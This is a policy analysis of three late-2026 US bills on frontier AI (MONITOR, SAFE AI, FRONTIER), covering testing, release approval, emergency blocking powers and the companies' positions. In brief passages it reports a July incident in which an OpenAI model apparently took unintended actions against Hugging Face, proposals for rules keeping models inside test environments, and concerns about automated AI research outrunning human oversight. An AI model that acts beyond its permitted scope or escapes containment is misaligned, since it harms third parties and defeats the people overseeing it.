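In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported licensing for the most capable models. Microsoft is not known to have repeated or withdrawn that support during the 2026 debate.

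Meta was not among the companies whose agreements with CAISI had been announced by May, and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied that month against even a voluntary federal review. He later signed the accord, which does not involve government testing.

Elon Musk has been the least consistent of the group. He supported a strict California safety bill in 2024, lobbied against the voluntary review in May 2026, and by mid-September was among the technology leaders seeking more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Such oversight could mean anything from incident reports to a licensing agency, so Congress cannot infer from his position how xAI would respond to an approval bill.

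### How far the companies' interests explain their positions

Stanciuc said of OpenAI that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". A test with a deadline and no veto is the regulation that interferes least with a launch. Such a test would also have helped OpenAI in June, when the White House delayed GPT-5.6 without giving a timetable. Lehane said he wanted a consistent process because hospitals, utilities and other defenders need new models quickly. Supplying them quickly is a real public benefit, and also a reason for OpenAI to sell its models sooner.

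But some of OpenAI's requests would burden OpenAI itself. Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would include his own company and spare most of its smaller competitors. If OpenAI had only wanted to avoid regulation, it could have stayed quiet, as Google and Microsoft largely did.

Anthropic's case is harder because the company had good reason to fear political abuse. The administration had called it a supply chain risk and then restricted its models under a law that Congress had not written for that purpose. Requiring a judge's agreement is a sensible response, and it would also protect Anthropic's competitors.

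The fear of abuse explains the rest of the draft less well. A hostile president could threaten to revoke an evaluator's license, which is a reason to limit the government's control over licenses. It is a weak reason to let evaluators certify themselves, or to tell judges to consider a developer's losses without mentioning the victims of a disaster. These provisions would help developers under any president. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

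That judgment is mostly fair for the October draft but goes a little too far for the company's whole record. Anthropic gave up revenue when it held back Mythos Preview, and the proposals in Amodei's November essay would leave it exposed to lawsuits and stricter state laws.

Congress could learn more by asking Anthropic whether it would accept the alternative Mowshowitz favored. Officials could block a model immediately under a formal procedure, and the developer could quickly challenge the block in court. This would keep the judge's role, which Cimino said was there to prevent abuse, but the example model would be off the market while the judge decided. If Anthropic accepted this, lawmakers would have good reason to believe that political abuse was its main concern.

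## The bills of late 2026: MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require government approval of new models. Six months earlier, Altman had asked Congress not to require this. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Lori Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of her June draft with Jay Obernolte.

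*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The power to block models conflicts with the central condition of OpenAI's June plan, which was that the same department would test the most capable models but have no veto.

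| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations |
| What a release requires | The regulator's approval | Meeting federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
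| How the government stops a model | It withholds approval | The commerce secretary blocks the release | It uses a power to block dangerous models |

### MONITOR: approval before every release

The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Humans First had asked for much the same thing in May. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, since OpenAI had already waited for government approval to release GPT-5.6. But the administration picked out particular models, while MONITOR would require approval for every model it covers.

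In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and to deal with foreign interference online. He was glad that the biggest AI companies wanted regulation. He especially liked the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside the companies to evaluate and report risks, and he wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

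The MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organizations for its tests, so the regulator would not need to hire a large testing staff. Testing capacity matters more under an approval regime than under any other, because slow testing delays every model in the queue. But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, as Bullock said of the auditors in the June draft. MONITOR partly guards against this by requiring the regulator to make its own decision.

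The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover MONITOR's deadline for a decision, its standard for refusing a model, or a developer's right to appeal. These provisions will largely determine how strict the bill is. American drug law shows how much the deadline rule can matter. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline.

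If MONITOR worked like the rule for drug trials, the example model would go on sale on day 30, ten days before the testers reported its serious cyber risk. If it worked like the rule for drug sales, the model would stay unreleased until the regulator had read the report and made a decision.

The stricter rule would leave a developer with few options if the regulator did nothing. Federal law lets a company sue over agency action that is "unreasonably delayed", but such a case can easily take longer than the eleven weeks between GPT-5.5's system card and the public launch of GPT-5.6. Congress could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal, which the developer could ask a judge to review while the model stayed unreleased. Lieu's shutdown bill has a similar rule for companies that ask the secretary to reconsider an order.

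The standard for refusal would matter most when the tests are inconclusive. A regulator could justify refusing the example model under almost any standard, because the testers found a specific flaw that nobody had fixed. Suppose instead that the testers had found no flaws but had managed only ten attempts at a simulated attack. The regulator could refuse the model and ask for more tests if the developer had to show that it was safe, but would have to approve it if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

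### SAFE AI: government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. She said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors published an outline on 19 November and kept asking experts for comments while they wrote the text. The outline included safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

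Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before the companies released them to the public or let their own staff use them. MIRI had criticized the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for not requiring testing before internal use, and this would largely fix that problem. It would also give developers earlier warnings. Suppose the developer finishes training the example model 30 days before day 0 and wants its engineers to use it immediately. If the 40-day evaluation starts then, the testers report the cyber risk on day 10, and the developer has 20 days to fix it before the planned release.

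The engineers would have to wait 40 days to use the new model, which is a drawback because companies increasingly rely on their latest models for research. The government could shorten the delay by allowing limited internal use after a shorter test. But it would then have to make sure that use by a few engineers did not expand to thousands of AI agents running on the company's computers.

The evaluators would check models against government safety standards. The commerce secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which would help when testers found a danger the standards did not cover. Such a broad power would be open to political abuse, so the appeals process would matter. The sponsors promise "due process", but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs does not explain how a company would challenge a blocking order.

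The emergency power has a narrower purpose. Jacobs said the government would use it against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The developer of the example model could argue, as it could under Anthropic's draft, that the danger is not immediate because nobody has yet planned an attack. Congress could rule out this argument by stating that a danger counts as immediate if the developer is about to make the model available to potential attackers.

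The Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent for placing government staff inside the companies they oversee. It keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar limit, and probably a waiting period before taking a job at a company they had tested.

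They would also be expensive by CAISI's standards. If the government placed six evaluators in each of five companies and paid each $169,000, a salary listed in NIST's 2027 budget request, their pay alone would cost about $5 million a year, half of CAISI's 2026 budget.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an incident like the one in July, Hugging Face would have a clearer basis for suing OpenAI. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer was careless, and the developer might reply that nobody could have predicted what its model would do. A rule that covers unintended actions could weaken this defense. The rule would probably not help the victim of a criminal who used the example model for a cyberattack, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

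Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills but think it would start far too slowly. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If OpenAI kept releasing models eleven weeks apart, it could release about seven in that time.

The delay would give the government time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a fixed date is better than the open-ended condition in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring evaluations within a few months and making the standards binding later. Evaluators would then learn how to test models while the emergency power was already available for the worst cases.

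### Limits on how fast AI develops

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act deals with models that help build their successors. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their frontier models gain new abilities, or on the inputs used to develop those models. It could also require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

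Inputs are easier to limit than the growth of capabilities, because a regulator can check how much computing power a company uses for experiments or how many AI agents it assigns to research. Growth in capabilities is harder to measure, because a test stops showing progress once models get nearly everything right, and companies could disagree about which test should replace it. An oversight rule could become a formality. If a researcher has to approve every experiment but AI agents propose 500 a day, the researcher will approve most of them without reading them.

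The argument about competition with China applies more strongly to these limits than to release approval, because the limits would slow research as well as sales and would not bind Chinese developers. The counterargument is that automated research might produce dangerous systems faster than anyone could test them, and checking each model before release would then be too late.

On 30 November, two days before the sponsors published their draft, Amodei had asked for speed limits, so at least one leading developer had accepted the idea in principle. But the bill, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, allows CAISI to impose limits without requiring it to. Trump had promised in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and an administration with that view could leave the power unused.

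### FRONTIER: private verifiers and emergency orders

Trahan's FRONTIER Act had a longer history than the other two bills. Obernolte introduced the original version in July as H.R. 9925, and its sponsors included Trahan, the Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and the Democrat Scott Peters, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan later revised the bill, but the details below come from the original version.

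The July bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total included both the original training and any substantial later modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have been just below the threshold, but a company that used another 2 × 10^24 operations to substantially modify it would have pushed it over. The bill could thus have covered a start-up that adapted someone else's downloadable model, though the heavier duties were for larger companies.

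The bill sorted developers into three tiers by revenue and spending. The spending test was meant to cover companies that had not yet earned much, which the June draft left out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the example of SSI, an AI company reportedly worth $32 billion. The bill would also have created a public federal registry of large frontier developers and required them to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department.

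Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under the June draft. According to the commentary, the definition covered four kinds of incident, three of which did not require any harm, so the government could learn about a near miss before it led to an attack. The definition would still need careful rules. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

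Under the bill, a private auditor would certify that a large developer was following its own safety framework. For the largest developers, a licensed private verification organization would also judge whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audited.

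Policy Gradients, a blog from the Foundation for American Innovation, praised this approach because it did not fix detailed technical standards in law. It argued that private specialists had more expertise and capacity than the government, and that the Commerce Department should intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This objection to the SAFE AI Act is reasonable if the Act's standards turn out to be too rigid, but a regulator can update its standards without a new law. If the rules rely on each company's own framework, two companies with equally dangerous models might also have to take different precautions.

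The July bill gave responsibility for all this to a new under secretary of commerce and did not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* warns that this official would become one of the most important AI regulators in the world, yet the commerce secretary could appoint anyone to the job without a Senate vote. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them.

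This could cause legal trouble for the emergency orders. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary could not make final decisions for the executive branch without review by a Senate-confirmed official. A company could raise the same objection to an order from the under secretary. To address it, Congress could let the commerce secretary review each order, which would give a political appointee the final decision, or require the Senate to confirm the under secretary.

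After the July incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to strengthen the FRONTIER Act by adding rules on keeping models inside their test environments, and he wanted a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House leaders had other plans, and the original bill remained in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, a major change for the Republicans who had joined Trahan partly to get a single national standard. Even Peters, a Democrat, had praised the July version for offering uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The change on state law is a likely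 reason, but neither is reported to have said so.

### The example model under the three bills

The table assumes that each bill covers the model and that the developer gives the testers access on day 0. For FRONTIER, it also assumes that the revision keeps the July standard for emergency orders.

| Bill | Day 30 | Day 40 and after |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | The model stays unreleased, unless a missed deadline counts as approval. | The testers report the serious cyber risk. The regulator can refuse approval until the developer fixes it. |
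| SAFE AI, once fully in force | The developer has to wait for the evaluators to finish. | The developer can't release the model if the flaw violates a federal standard. The secretary can also block it. |
| SAFE AI, during the first 18 months | The developer releases the model. | The secretary can stop the model if the danger is serious and immediate. |
| FRONTIER | The developer releases the model. | The Commerce Department can stop the model if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. |

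MONITOR and the full version of SAFE AI would probably lead to the same result for this model, although only MONITOR requires formal approval. The difference would be clearer if the testers finished on day 25 and found nothing wrong. The developer could then release the model on day 30 under SAFE AI unless the secretary blocked it, but would still need the regulator's approval under MONITOR.

An emergency order under FRONTIER could come too late if the developer published the model's weights on day 30. The government might know enough to issue one before then, since testers often find problems before they finish. But an official would have to act on incomplete evidence, while MONITOR would keep the model unreleased by default.

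### How companies, safety groups and Republicans responded

No leading AI company is known to have taken a public position on any of the three bills by 4 December. That week, Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That goal is compatible with all three bills and with OpenAI's June blueprint, so the call is little evidence of whether OpenAI would now accept a government veto.

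Anthropic would have a harder time opposing SAFE AI than MONITOR. In his November essay, Amodei asked for outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and a federal law that left most states free to go further. SAFE AI includes a version of each. The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic would let the commerce secretary block a model without a judge's prior approval, since its October draft would have required the department to go to court.

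In September, before these bills appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter with three demands: binding government standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states. They called these "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. SAFE AI meets all three, but FRONTIER falls short because it has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues called the introduction of the bills "an immensely positive sign".

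Republican support was still limited, and Maloy was the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills. Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored Lieu's shutdown bill, argued in an article for Transformer that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. That position could fit an emergency power more easily than a requirement that every model be approved.

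The three bills would also conflict with positions other Republicans had taken. In September Cruz blocked Warner's bill because he thought it gave a federal board too much authority, even though that board, unlike each of the new regulators, could not have refused a release. In March the White House had told Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, and in the fall Trump still opposed general limits on developers.

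### What could pass in the new Congress

The bills arrived about a month before the end of the current Congress, too late for the usual hearings and committee votes, so they serve mainly as starting points for 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them with changes and could incorporate comments on the SAFE AI draft.

Democratic control will help most in the House, where a simple majority can pass a bill and the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor. In September, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In a December article, Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver the safeguards voters wanted. Democrats will first have to agree on whether private verifiers or government evaluators should test the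 models.

Passing a bill will be harder in the Senate. Schiff will need several Republicans to reach 60 votes for MONITOR, and Cantwell may prefer her own framework, under which an independent auditor would clear a model for release. Her framework and the SAFE AI Act both use mandatory federal standards, so combining them would be easier than persuading her to support FRONTIER, which has no such standards.

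Democrats could pass funding more easily. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority. Senators could use it to give CAISI more money, but almost certainly not to create an approval requirement, because the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Trump would still have to sign the bill. He might accept a modest increase for CAISI, since his administration requested $27 million for the center.

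Congress could also attach an AI measure to the annual defense bill, which it nearly always passes. Vetoing that bill is politically damaging for a president. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. A requirement to test models for cyberattack and weapons risks would fit a defense bill well, but a requirement to license every advanced model would be harder to include without losing Republican votes.

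Any deal will probably have to settle again whether federal rules should override state laws. Obernolte could persuade other Republicans to support a revised FRONTIER Act, but he has consistently wanted a national standard. One compromise would replace only state rules that duplicate the federal ones and leave states free to regulate other risks. The clause would need careful wording, because companies would argue that many state laws were duplicates.

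Democrats also have to decide how much power to give an administration they distrust. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act after 20 July 2027, most of the rules would take effect after Trump's term ends in January 2029, because the bill delays them by 18 months. But his commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, before the government had written the standards meant to guide decisions about models. Quick court review and a requirement to publish the reasons for each order would make that power harder to misuse. The administration already restricts models through export controls and informal pressure, so a law with those protections could leave developers better off.
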